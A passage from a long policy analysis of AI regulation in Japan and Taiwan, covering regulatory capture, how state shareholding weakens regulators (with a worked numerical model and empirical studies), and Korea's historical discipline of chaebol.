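The first public test of the act involved a foreign company. In January 2026 users of the social network X were making fake sexual images of real people with Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's xAI. The Cabinet Office asked X to make immediate improvements but had received no reply by 16 January, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures. Bernama reported that the government might issue guidance under the act if nothing improved.

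That was a weak threat, because a company that had ignored a request could also ignore guidance. Japanese ministries have long steered companies with non-binding requests, known as administrative guidance, but a foreign platform that needs no licence or subsidy from them has much less reason to comply.

There were difficulties besides Grok. In November 2026 the government's review panel wrote that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries that officials carried out under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The panel did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so the public cannot tell whether any of the companies was a Japanese developer that METI supports. The companies that did not cooperate have so far suffered no visible financial or reputational harm.

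### Japan prepares to add penalties

These failures and a rise in cyberattacks using AI have led the government to rewrite the act. According to 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), the work began on 22 October, when Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, opened a new council to spread AI through Japanese society. He told Toshiharu Furukawa, the digital minister, to describe by the end of the year what government, industry and daily life should look like in 2030 once they had adopted AI. He also told Furukawa to revise the AI law and strengthen the AI Safety Institute, so Furukawa also has a dual mandate. Kihara set a year-end deadline for the main proposals on promoting AI, and left "strengthening AI governance" to be worked out in the new year.

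Work on the safety rules has moved quickly. A seven-member working group first met on 28 October and had an outline of the new rules by 18 November. Its chair is a professor at the University of Tokyo, and its other members are two professors, two lawyers, a representative of the business federation Keidanren, and Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). ABEJA has developed models with support from GENIAC, a METI programme that helps Japanese developers pay for computing power. No member comes from a consumer or patients' organisation.

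The group also questioned six companies: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms or parent companies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose pre-release duties, and wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company, wanted protection for trade secrets and worried that rules that did not reach foreign companies would burden only domestic ones. The Cabinet Office kept the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI confidential.

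The group's outline would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It covers models that people could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, and models that behave in unexpected ways. The government could demand information, recommend changes and then order them. The rules would apply to foreign services once enough people in Japan used them. The outline also gives the AI Safety Institute a larger role.

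Much of this matches what the companies requested, such as protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and equal treatment of foreign providers. That is weak evidence of capture, because a neutral expert could want all three and the companies lost on the main point. Google had argued against a rigid approach, but the outline contains binding duties. Developers do benefit from the group's decision to rule out direct penalties for what a company does or fails to do in developing AI. A company that neglects safety would break the law, but the government could punish it only if the company then ignored an official demand or order. Korea's act works in much the same way. The outline also leaves out emergency orders, which a member had raised.

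The government presented its plans for the bill on 27 November. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press, in a report carried by Tuoi Tre News as *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), interpreted the duty to prevent cyberattacks as aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) adds details missing from the earlier outline: fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, inspections of company premises, and a power to name companies that do not comply. The institute would assess how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. Faisal expects the bill to go to the Diet in 2027, so its provisions could still change.

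A fine of 100 million yen would be nearly 30 times Korea's maximum. It would still be trivial for OpenAI or Google, and far below the European Union's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The prison term might worry managers more than the fine, and inspections would help officials obtain evidence that a company had withheld. But going from recommendation to order to penalty could take weeks or months, and a developer could release a dangerous model in the meantime.

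It is also unclear whether the new rules will apply to any company that METI supports. The working group wants a threshold based on a model's ability and its number of users in Japan, but has not said what that threshold will be. If it covers only the strongest American and Chinese models, the government could enforce the act vigorously for years without having to restrain a Japanese developer.

### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

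Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the act took effect on 14 January 2026. It sets seven principles for the government's own work on AI, including human autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability. *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, by Tseng and Cheng, summarises the main provisions. The cabinet (the Executive Yuan) must set up a national committee to coordinate AI policy. The government must prevent AI from infringing people's rights, and products that it classes as high-risk must carry clear warnings. The government must also settle who is liable for harm from high-risk AI and how victims can obtain compensation or insurance payments.

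The act contains no penalties. It leaves binding rules to the regulators of each sector, who have two years, until January 2028, to revise the laws they administer. A bank that misuses AI therefore answers to the financial regulator, and a company selling an AI medical device answers to the health authorities, in both cases under older laws.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs is supposed to make these regulators work consistently. It sent a draft risk framework to the Executive Yuan in March 2026, and a version followed on 7 July. Under the ministry's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, each regulator lists the ways its industry uses AI or may soon use it, identifies the kinds of risk, judges how serious they are, and plans a response. The regulator keeps the final say and must turn the framework into rules it can enforce.

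This arrangement lets people who understand the setting make the decisions. A health official knows far better than an AI specialist what happens in a ward when a diagnostic system fails. Sector regulators are also less likely than a technology ministry to treat an AI developer's success as their own goal.

Sector regulators have trouble overseeing general-purpose models, which do not belong to a single sector. If a model could help an amateur attack a hospital's network, the health authorities could require the hospital to improve its defences, but they have no obvious power over the developer. The same model might also endanger banks and power stations. Three regulators could then each assess the risk to their own industry, while none had the authority to delay the release. A warning label would not help much either, because it is unlikely to deter an attacker.

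### The dispute over who is in charge

Officials and lawmakers disagreed over whether the act should name an authority. NSTC's first draft, published in July 2024, named none. The Ministry of Digital Affairs took over the bill from NSTC in 2025 and guided it to passage, according to the ministry's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. The legislature then made NSTC the central authority responsible for the law.

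There is a reasonable case against naming a central authority for AI. AI affects the work of every ministry, a basic law mainly instructs the government, and other regulators might use a central authority as an excuse to wait. The argument for naming one is that someone has to answer for dangers that fall between two regulators. Naming NSTC gave the legislature a body to question, but it did not give NSTC the power to fine a developer or suspend a model.

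NSTC is also an odd choice of overseer because it funds research and runs the science parks where Taiwan's chipmakers have many of their factories. Since 2023 it has led the development of TAIDE, a family of state-built language models meant to handle traditional Chinese and local knowledge better than foreign models do. TAIDE began as an adaptation of a small model from the American company Meta, and models of that size pose little danger of the kind that would justify a suspension. But if NSTC one day backs a much stronger model, it will be both the developer and the authority under the AI Basic Act.

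### Taiwan's public money

The act requires the government to fund AI and manage its risks. The government must provide sufficient budgets, research subsidies, tax incentives and places where companies can test new systems. When the act passed, the digital ministry promised a "generous AI budget" and said the government would "spare no effort" in promoting the industry, on a foundation of human rights protection.

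The National Development Fund, Taiwan's main state investment fund, buys shares in companies and holds the state's stake in the chipmaker TSMC. It has set aside NT$10 billion, roughly US$300 million, to invest in AI start-ups alongside private investors. The Ministry of Digital Affairs runs the scheme, so it helps choose which AI companies receive public capital while telling other regulators how to judge the risks of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* also gives the ministry the job of developing tools and methods for evaluating AI systems.

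The sums are small compared with Korea's plan to put $3.5 billion into one frontier project, and the fund spreads them over many small companies, so a ministry can tolerate the failure of one start-up. Taiwan's government has much more at stake in chips than in AI models, so for now its conflict of interest over AI models is milder than Korea's or Japan's.

### Why both governments chose soft rules

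In the Basic Plan, Japan's government admits that the country trails comparable countries in AI investment and has been slow to use AI in business and daily life. It wants Japan to be "the world's most friendly country" for developing and using AI. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has described public and private spending on AI as "crisis-management investment", which makes delaying a domestic model look like a security risk. Taiwan's government hopes to build on the island's strength in semiconductors.

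Both also argue that existing laws deal with most harms. Medical, financial and privacy laws still apply when a company uses AI, and adding a general AI law could require two sets of reports on the same product. Japan's working group agreed that existing laws cover most risks, and still concluded that regulating the development and use of AI as such would be inappropriate. Members warned that companies might hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied to them.

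The same group raised the best objections. Its members noted that sector laws apply close to the point of use, so nothing governs the stage when a company builds and experiments with a model. One member thought some disclosure might now have to become compulsory, because voluntary requests for information only partly work. The refusals under Article 16 support this view, and a government that relies on voluntary disclosure learns most from companies with little to hide.

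Japan has been more willing to punish companies over personal data. In July 2026 the Diet added administrative fines to the privacy law, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026). A separate commission enforces that law and is not responsible for promoting the AI industry. It can pursue a developer that mishandles personal data, but it has no authority over a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

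### Who invests, tests, punishes and publishes?

| | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Who invests? | METI, partly through IPA | NSTC, and the National Development Fund with the Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Who tests? | The AI Safety Institute, inside IPA | Sector regulators, with tools from the Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Who can punish? | Nobody under the AI law until the amendment passes | Sector regulators, under their own laws |
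| Who must publish? | No AI developer or tester has to publish safety results | No general duty to publish test results, but high-risk products must carry warnings |

Japan is closer to having a complete system. It has a fast-growing testing body and may soon have compulsory reports, inspections and orders. Its weakest point is that IPA is involved in both testing and investment. Moving the institute to the Cabinet Office would separate the two without changing the institute's work, although the Cabinet Office also serves the headquarters that promotes AI.

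Taiwan separates enforcement from investment more cleanly, because its financial and health regulators do not own shares in AI start-ups. But those regulators can act only within their own sectors, and the two bodies that look at AI as a whole both promote it. Taiwan could use the revision of its sector laws, due by January 2028, to decide who may stop a general-purpose model.

Neither country requires anyone to publish safety test results. Japan's proposal to name companies that defy recommendations or orders would reveal some disputes, but only after private requests had failed. It would not reveal a case in which the institute found a serious fault in METI's own model and the government decided against a recommendation.

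## How does a state's stake in a firm change the regulator's incentives?

If Japan's AI Safety Institute found a serious fault in the model that METI is paying for, acting on it would delay METI's project and cost it money. In Korea, a safety order against the planned frontier company would also reduce the value of the state's shares. These incentives seem likely to make officials more lenient, but how much depends on what else they care about, and some research suggests that state owners can make companies follow rules better.

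### Why regulators go easy on companies

The economist George Stigler, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), treated regulation as something industries seek and obtain for their own benefit. A company may gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so it has good reason to lobby for one and support friendly politicians, while each member of the public loses only a little and may never notice. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate it with the idea. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that his argument holds in some cases but not all. Where it does hold, a company with a state stake has less need to lobby, because the government already wants it to do well.

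In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole explain leniency by what the company knows and the legislature does not. The legislature relies on an agency to find out facts about the company, such as its true costs. If reporting those facts would cost the company money, it can afford to offer officials something for their silence, such as a well-paid job later. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an industry has more power when it knows much more than the legislature does, and that the best defence is to reduce how much the industry can gain or lose from regulation.

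In AI safety, the information worth hiding would be a bad test result. The theory assumes that someone above the agency wants to know about it and will reward officials for reporting it, but a minister whose government owns part of the company might prefer not to know.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) surveys these theories and others in which companies influence officials through future jobs, selective information or threats. It defines capture broadly, as any way in which special interests affect what the state does. That definition includes a great deal of ordinary lobbying, much of which would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's stricter test. The review concentrates on utilities, where the usual question is whether prices are too high, so it is a less certain guide to safety regulation.

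A state's stake can also create a commitment problem, even without lobbying or secrets. A government may sincerely promise to punish a company it supports, then find that punishment would destroy something it has already paid for. Edwards and Waverman (2006) describe how governments that planned to sell their telephone companies were tempted to hold back competition until the sale, to keep the share price up. They quote a remark attributed to Michael Beesley, an adviser on Britain's telecoms reforms, that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". If Korea's government plans to sell its shares in the frontier company, it will have a reason to avoid bad news about the company before the sale.

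Each explanation predicts a different kind of failure. Stigler's predicts that the rules themselves will be weak, because companies helped to shape them. Laffont and Tirole's predicts that officials will sometimes know about dangers they do not report. The commitment explanation predicts rules that look strict when written but that officials stop enforcing once the government has invested.

### A worked example

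A simple model shows how a stake can change a decision. All its numbers are invented.

A regulator is deciding whether to order a company to delay the release of an AI model. The order would cost the company C and prevent an accident that would otherwise happen with probability p and do harm H to the public. Society as a whole gains from the order if the expected harm, pH, is greater than C.

The regulator feels only part of either amount. It feels a fraction b of the public harm, for example because voters would blame it for an accident. It also feels a fraction s + k of the company's loss, where s is the state's share of the company and k is the political credit that officials expect from the company's success. It therefore issues the order if

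b × pH > (s + k) × C

Suppose the expected harm is 400 billion won and the order would cost 300 billion, so society would gain 100 billion from the order. Let b be 0.25 and k be 0.1. If the state owns no shares, the regulator compares 0.25 × 400 = 100 with 0.1 × 300 = 30 and issues the order. If the state owns 30% of the company, the weight on the cost rises to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the regulator compares the same 100 with 0.4 × 300 = 120 and does not issue the order.

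| | Expected harm at which it acts, billion won | Does it act at 400? |
|---|---|---|
| What would be best for society | above 300 | yes |
| Regulator with no stake | above 120 | yes |
| Regulator with a 30% stake | above 480 | no |
| Regulator with a 30% stake and more liability for harm | above 240 | yes |

The regulator with no stake also makes mistakes, because it issues an order that costs more than it saves when the expected harm is between 120 and 300 billion won. Developers often complain about such orders, and in this case they would be right. With a 30% stake, the regulator makes the opposite mistake and allows the model's release when the expected harm is between 300 and 480 billion won. A 15% stake would happen to give the right answer every time, because the regulator would then feel a quarter of the harm and a quarter of the cost. The argument against state shareholding must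 therefore be that it can make the regulator feel a much larger share of the company's loss than of the public's, not that any concern for the company's costs is corrupting.

One remedy is to make the government bear more of the harm. A law might require the ministry to compensate victims from its own budget if it ignored a known danger. If this raised b to 0.5, the regulator with a 30% stake would compare 200 billion won with 120 billion and issue the order. It would be slightly too strict, but only when the expected harm was between 240 and 300 billion won. Making the company liable for all the harm could also help, because its owners would rather lose 300 billion won to a delay than face an expected bill of 400 billion. Liability works less well when the damages would exceed everything the company owns.

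The model is crude because it treats the government as one decision-maker. If the Korea Development Bank held the shares, s might be close to zero for MSIT. But k has the same effect as s, so a regulator with no stake would also fail to act if k were 0.4.

### National champions and political credit

Companies can try to raise k. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American AI companies have presented themselves as essential to national security while asking for relief from regulation. As early as 2018, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared to tell the Senate, according to his notes, that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that breaking them up would strengthen Chinese ones. In Korea and Japan, ministers themselves already make a similar argument.

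*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts that AI regulation will be especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of them said the industry gains influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials consider. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption, and treats the risk of capture as one reason to avoid a central government regulator. A private overseer might not be swayed by ministers' hopes for a national champion, but it would have its own reason to be lenient if it depended on developers for its income.

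This work mostly covers the United States and how companies influence rules. Regulators have made too few enforcement decisions against AI developers for anyone to measure whether state backing affects those decisions.

### What the company knows and expects

The worked example assumed that the regulator knew the expected harm. Suppose the company withholds its worst test results, and a regulator with no stake believes the expected harm is 100 billion won rather than 400 billion. It compares 25 billion with 30 billion and does nothing. A ministry with a 30% stake and a seat on the board might know the true figure but would still do nothing, because 100 billion is less than 120 billion.

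It would be better for the shareholder to pass the test results to a regulator with no stake in the firm, which would then act. But the state's shares would lose 90 billion won in value if the regulator issued an order, so the officials who manage them have little reason to share the results unless the law requires it.

The state's stake can also weaken the company's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose safeguards costing 50 billion won would remove the danger beforehand. The company would pay for them if it expected an order that would cost it 300 billion won. But if it knows that the state owns 30%, it can repeat the regulator's calculation, predict that no order will come, and decide not to buy the safeguards.

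In that case the government also ends up worse off by its own standards. It would bear only 20 billion won of the cost of the safeguards, against 100 billion won of the expected harm, so it would much prefer the company to buy them. But it cannot get the company to do so with a threat the company does not believe. A government that expects to be tempted therefore has a selfish reason to hand the decision to someone without a stake, and to do so before it invests.

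### How regulators treat what governments own

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do similar work under the same American laws. It uses records on about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on about 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for factors such as facility size, earlier violations, and local poverty and unemployment.

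Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate air pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be serious violators. Each gap is only about one percentage point, because most facilities obey the law. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more failures to test the water or report the results properly.

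Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public plant or hospital than a private one for violating air pollution rules, but they were almost equally likely to punish either in some way, such as with a warning or an order. They took formal action slightly less often against public water utilities, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for leniency therefore comes mainly from the fines. The difference in air pollution violations also becomes statistically insignificant when the comparison includes every type of large polluter.

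Konisky and Teodoro think that a regulator has less to gain from punishing a public body. Taxpayers pay the fine, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies who can overturn a decision. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress. An order overturned in this way has not survived political pressure, as credible enforcement must.

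These results apply only partly to AI. Most of the public facilities belonged to cities or states, so the regulator and the owner were often part of different governments. MSIT would be closer to the company's owner, so it could be more lenient. But a large fine would hurt an AI company with private shareholders more than it hurts a city hospital, and the company would lose customers to competitors if it became known as unsafe.

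Studies from China also suggest that environmental rules constrain state firms less. Maurel and Pernet, in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, examined limits on sulphur dioxide that China introduced in 2006. Emissions fell in the cities with the strictest controls, but private companies accounted for the success, and industries dominated by state firms responded less. A company with a soft budget constraint, the economist János Kornai's term, expects the state to cover its losses, so it has less to fear from a fine. Eaton and Kostka (2017) attribute violations by firms under China's central government to protection for national champions and weak environmental agencies, though they also found that officials were becoming more determined and inventive.

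Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003) studied how factories in the city of Zhenjiang bargained over pollution charges. State-owned factories had more bargaining power than private ones, and factories in financial trouble had more than financially healthy ones. If the same is true of AI, a frontier company that runs short of money may become harder to punish just when it is most tempted to skip safety work. Factories that attracted more public complaints had less bargaining power. Complaints plausibly raise b in the model, which is a reason to publish test results even if the regulator has weak legal powers.

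The clearest evidence that a regulator's independence can offset the state's interest comes from Edwards and Waverman's study of telephone companies in the 15 countries that made up the European Union between 1997 and 2003. At the time, new competitors had to pay the established company each time they connected a call to its network, and regulators oversaw the price. At an average level of regulatory independence, a wholly state-owned company could charge 0.46 euro cents a minute more than a fully private one, a difference of over 40% of the average price.

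Edwards and Waverman also scored regulators on 12 formal features, such as fixed terms for their leaders and adequate staff. Each extra feature reduced the state-owned company's advantage by about 0.2 cents, so having two more than the average regulator nearly removed it. The score made no measurable difference where the state owned no shares, so formal independence seems to matter most where the state has a financial stake.

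That is encouraging, although telephone companies are better placed than the public to notice and contest a biased decision. The study also cannot rule out that countries that gave their regulators more independence were already more willing to treat newcomers fairly.

### Where political ties have their effect

Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, separated political favour from ownership. They studied American companies that had donated to candidates in elections decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so companies that backed the winner should otherwise resemble those that backed the loser.

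The EPA investigated both groups about equally often, and their emissions were similar, but it took fewer enforcement actions against the companies whose candidate had won, and they paid lower penalties. The difference was greater when the politician had more influence over the EPA, for example through a seat on a relevant committee, and when the company mattered more to the politician. The agency was apparently just as willing to look for violations by connected companies but less willing to punish them. This fits the idea that closeness does more damage when officials decide and punish than when they gather information.

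A firm's ties to the state can also worsen the information available about it. Biddle, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese companies with politically connected chief executives committed more frauds and received smaller penalties, and that their frauds took longer to come to light.

### Does the size of the stake matter?

The state may own less than half of Korea's frontier company, so studies of wholly public bodies are an imperfect guide. *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison because it covers software security and measures state stakes of every size. It tracks 6,211 of China's most popular mobile apps through 2016 and 2017. A testing company had checked every version of each app for 120 kinds of security flaw. In June 2016, China's draft Cybersecurity Law, which set specific fines for companies that failed to deal with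 such flaws, gained preliminary approval.

After that, apps from firms with substantial state ownership, especially those registered as state-owned, improved by about 5–7% more than apps from private firms. Apps from firms with a minority state stake improved by about 2–3% less than those from private firms. Lin and colleagues explain this by two effects that grow at different rates. Even a small stake brings some protection from regulators, but only a controlling stake lets the state appoint the managers, who then have to obey to keep their careers.

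A minority stake in an AI developer might therefore be the worst size for safety, since it would give the company a protector without giving the state control. But the evidence for this is limited. The average app had about 26 flaws, so the shortfall in firms with minority state stakes was probably less than one flaw per app. In half of the firms with any state money, the state held 10% or less, well below what Korea seems to be planning. Managers of Chinese state firms also face a kind of political discipline that a Korean chief executive does not. The study measured the behavior of companies rather than regulators, so the regulators' leniency is an inference. Still, Lin and colleagues think the pattern comes from the state's double role as shareholder and regulator, and could therefore appear in democracies.

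### Can an owner make a company safer?

The results for majority-owned firms support the case for public ownership. A regulator sees the information it knows to request, while a large shareholder may hear about a failed test or an engineer's concerns through ordinary business. A shareholder can also replace managers, and an investor can refuse to fund the next stage of a project, both of which are faster than a court case.

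Access to a company's internal information helps only if the information reaches someone who will act on it. Directors normally have to keep the company's secrets, so the law or the investment contract would have to let the state's directors give safety information to the regulator, and preferably require them to. The officials who manage the state's shares should not know when inspectors are coming, because they could warn the company. Lin and colleagues recount that state-owned coal mines in China often learned of safety inspections in advance and suspended production to hide their violations.

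The power to appoint directors helps safety only if the government has enough votes, or a veto like the one Japan's golden share gives it over Rapidus, and wants safety more than an early release. Lin and colleagues note that state investors in Brazil used board seats to protect jobs and control prices. A director whom the government appoints to make a national AI project succeed could just as easily press for a faster launch.

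Personal penalties might change that. Liu, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China*, studied a policy that holds managers of state firms accountable for serious misconduct for life, with penalties including pay cuts, dismissal and industry bans. They used data on listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2013 to 2021. Provinces and cities adopted the policy at different times, so they could compare firms it already covered with others. The policy lowered a firm's chance of a recorded environmental violation in a given year by 2.8 percentage points, a large effect given the average of 4.8%. Some of that drop may reflect better concealment, because the data include only violations that environmental bureaus disclosed. The state already owned these firms before the policy, so ownership alone had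 evidently not been enough to prevent violations.

The government can tie money to safety only if it pays in stages. If the state in the worked example bought its 30% in three equal parts and tested the model after the first, it would own 10% at the time of the test. It would compare 100 with only 60, so it would issue the order it would have avoided after buying all the shares. The contract would have to state the safety conditions before the first payment, and someone other than the investing ministry would have to judge whether the company had met them.

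Such conditions might put off private investors, who are wary of investing alongside governments that interfere, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite. Clear conditions that everyone has read beforehand should worry them less than a minister's later demands. The government must also be willing to stop paying, which is harder. Korean governments could once do this, when they used bank credit to control large companies. If the project has no domestic rival to take over the money, the company will know that stopping payment means giving up the national model.

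## Could the Korean state discipline the chaebol it had built up?

Park Chung-hee, a general, ruled South Korea from 1961 until his assassination in 1979. He wanted companies large enough to compete with Japan's, so his government gave a few chaebol cheap loans, licences to enter new industries and protection from imports. It could also withdraw this support. Soon after taking power it nationalised the banks, which let officials decide who could borrow and at what interest rate.

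### Credit in exchange for exports

Each year officials added up the export forecasts of individual firms to set a national target. They compared it with actual exports at monthly meetings that the president chaired, according to K-Developedia, an online archive of Korean development policy. Between 1966 and 1972, exporters could borrow at interest rates up to 17 percentage points lower than other companies paid. A company with 1 billion won of export credit could therefore save up to 170 million won a year, which it stood to lose if it stopped exporting.

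In *Asia's Next Giant*, Amsden (1989) called export targets the sternest discipline of the period, because officials pressed them on virtually every large firm, regardless of its political connections. In *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), she added that even a modest export target gives officials a clear standard for judging a subsidized company. Managers can exaggerate a factory's productivity more easily than they can fabricate export sales.

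The government also refused to rescue badly run firms. Shinjin had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s, but it could not survive the oil shock of the 1970s and competition from Hyundai's new car, the Pony. The government, as Shinjin's banker, transferred Shinjin's holdings to Daewoo. The country's largest cement producer went bankrupt after trying to improve an old technology instead of adopting a new one, and its plant went to a chaebol that belonged to an elder of the ruling party. Amsden conceded that the new owners were typically friends of the government, and that most of those friends had needed a bailout at some point. Both companies were already failing, so these cases do not show that the government could stop a thriving one.

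Export targets also measured only sales abroad. A factory that injured its workers or poisoned a river could meet its target as easily as a careful one, and perhaps more cheaply. Amsden acknowledged that the government repressed labour, that employers exploited women in particular, and that pollution was "extreme". Korean workers appeared to have the longest working week in the world. Officials who met every month to examine exports could presumably have examined accidents too, but accidents did not affect a company's credit.

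### The break-up of Kukje

Kukje had grown from a shoe business in Busan into Korea's seventh-largest chaebol, with 38,800 employees in 1984. In *Legal Change in Post-Authoritarian South Korea*, the law professor Joongi Kim (2003) describes how the government destroyed Kukje in a few weeks.

In December 1984 the Ministry of Finance cut off a type of short-term credit on which Kukje depended. On 7 February 1985 President Chun Doo-hwan, the general who had taken power after Park's death, approved a plan to sell Kukje's main businesses to three other companies. Nobody consulted Korea First Bank, Kukje's main lender. On the ministry's instructions, the bank took control of the group's finances, and it promised support if Kukje restructured quickly. On 21 February the bank's staff learned from a ministry press release that their bank was breaking up the group.

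Kukje was in real trouble, with debts about eight times its equity, a loss of 30.7 billion won in 1984, and unqualified relatives in its senior posts. But its founder, Yang Jung-mo, blamed politics. He suggested that he had donated too little to foundations the government favoured, arrived late at a presidential dinner because of a snowstorm, and been blamed for the ruling party's poor election result in Busan. The companies that took over Kukje's businesses received generous help. One of them, Hanil, had 100 billion won of debt forgiven and got 15 years to repay another 150 billion.

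The Constitutional Court later found that the government had partly meant to warn other chaebol that they too could be broken up if they were badly managed. Their owners may instead have concluded that they could avoid a break-up by donating more and arriving on time. If companies can't tell which rule a punished company broke, the punishment doesn't teach them to follow it.

The Constitutional Court of Korea held in *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993) that the break-up violated the constitution because no statute had authorised it. Yang recovered little. Another court refused to make Hanil return the shares it had bought, reasoning that the government's misconduct did not make a private contract void.

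The Constitutional Court's ruling concerned the seizure of a company, which is much more drastic than ending a subsidy. Even so, the ruling gives MSIT a legal reason to set out in advance, in a law or contract, any safety conditions on its GPUs and investment.

### Why the banks lost their hold

Park's method depended on companies having nowhere else to borrow. In the 1980s the government privatised the commercial banks, although it kept much of its influence over them. The chaebol turned increasingly to insurers, investment trusts and merchant banks, which the government barely regulated. By 1991 these lenders supplied 45% of the 30 largest chaebol's borrowing, according to Joongi Kim.

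Democracy, which returned in 1988, gave owners more room to resist. In 1992 Chung Ju-yung, the founder of Hyundai, ran for president. On the day he established his party, the tax office announced a charge of 136 billion won against the group. Officials then blocked its share and bond issues, and a bank refused it new loans until it had repaid earlier ones. Chung came third with 16% of the vote. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison for offences that included taking 43.3 billion won from a Hyundai company for his campaign. An appeal court suspended the sentence because of his age and his contribution to the economy, and the president pardoned him in 1994.

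Hyundai survived the government's pressure. The government could still make business very difficult for one of the largest chaebol, but it did so when the group's founder became a political rival.

Letting the chaebol fail was also becoming more dangerous. The combined assets of the top 30 rose from 97 trillion won in 1990 to 348 trillion in 1997, and for most of that time their debts were around four times their equity.

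### The 1997 crisis and Daewoo

Under Park, the government had used loans to control companies, but Hanbo, once the 14th-largest chaebol, was able to control its lenders with bribes. Its founder, Chung Tae-soo, paid politicians and bankers to keep financing a huge steelworks, until the group's debts were 19 times its equity. Hanbo filed for bankruptcy in January 1997, and half of the 30 largest chaebol eventually collapsed in the crisis that followed. In December 1997, Korea had to accept a $55 billion rescue package from the International Monetary Fund.

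The reforms after the crisis relied more on investors and less on ministries. The government gave shareholders stronger rights, tightened accounting and disclosure rules, allowed full foreign ownership and made bankruptcy procedures more effective. It also pressed the chaebol to cut their debts to twice their equity by the end of 1999, which gave officials a measure as clear as an export target.

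Daewoo cooperated least. It owed $47 billion and had supplied more than a tenth of Korea's exports in 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Korea gets serious with its big businesses*. It kept borrowing through 1998 even as the government urged it to cut its debts. At the end of July 1999, the government and the Financial Supervisory Commission, then the financial regulator, announced plans to dismantle the group. The commission's head, Lee Hun-jai, had once sat on Daewoo's board, but Euromoney's *Korea* found that Daewoo got no favourable treatment as a result. A Korean regulator can therefore act against a former employer, which is mildly reassuring about a science minister who came from LG.

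Daewoo's break-up also shows that a chaebol's size did not always protect its owner. But the government acted only after the group had run short of cash and asked its creditors for help, and by then it was too late to prevent the failure.

### Do chaebol leaders get lighter sentences?

Korean courts have convicted many chaebol leaders since the return of democracy, but few have stayed in prison for long. In August 1996 a court sentenced four tycoons to prison for bribing former president Roh Tae-woo and gave five others suspended sentences, as the Los Angeles Times' *4 S. Korean Tycoons Get Prison in Bribery Case* reported. One of the five was Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee. In 2008 prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and breach of his duty to shareholders, after disclosures by Samsung's former chief lawyer, Kim Yong-chul. He received another suspended sentence in August 2009. President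 Lee Myung-bak pardoned him that December so he could help with Korea's bid for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and he was back in charge of Samsung by March 2010.

*What Constitutes "Too Big to Jail?"* (Choi, Kang and Lee, 2018) examined the sentences of 252 corporate offenders whom Korean courts convicted between 2000 and 2007. Defendants connected to a chaebol were 9.9% less likely to go to prison than the others, and those who did go received terms 19 months shorter. The quality of their lawyers did not explain the gap. Defendants from the ten largest groups were 11.2% less likely to go to prison, compared with 8.7% for those from smaller chaebol, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance.

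Much of the leniency went to defendants who had moved money between companies in the same group. Judges often accepted that they had done so to help a struggling affiliate and had gained nothing themselves. The shareholders of the company that gave up the money still lost it, though the offence might have been less selfish. ProMarket describes another common argument, that founding families are so valuable to the economy that punishing them may not serve the public. In 1990, a court suspended the sentence of Hanbo's founder in one scandal because of his contribution to economic development, but he was sentenced to 15 years after Hanbo collapsed.

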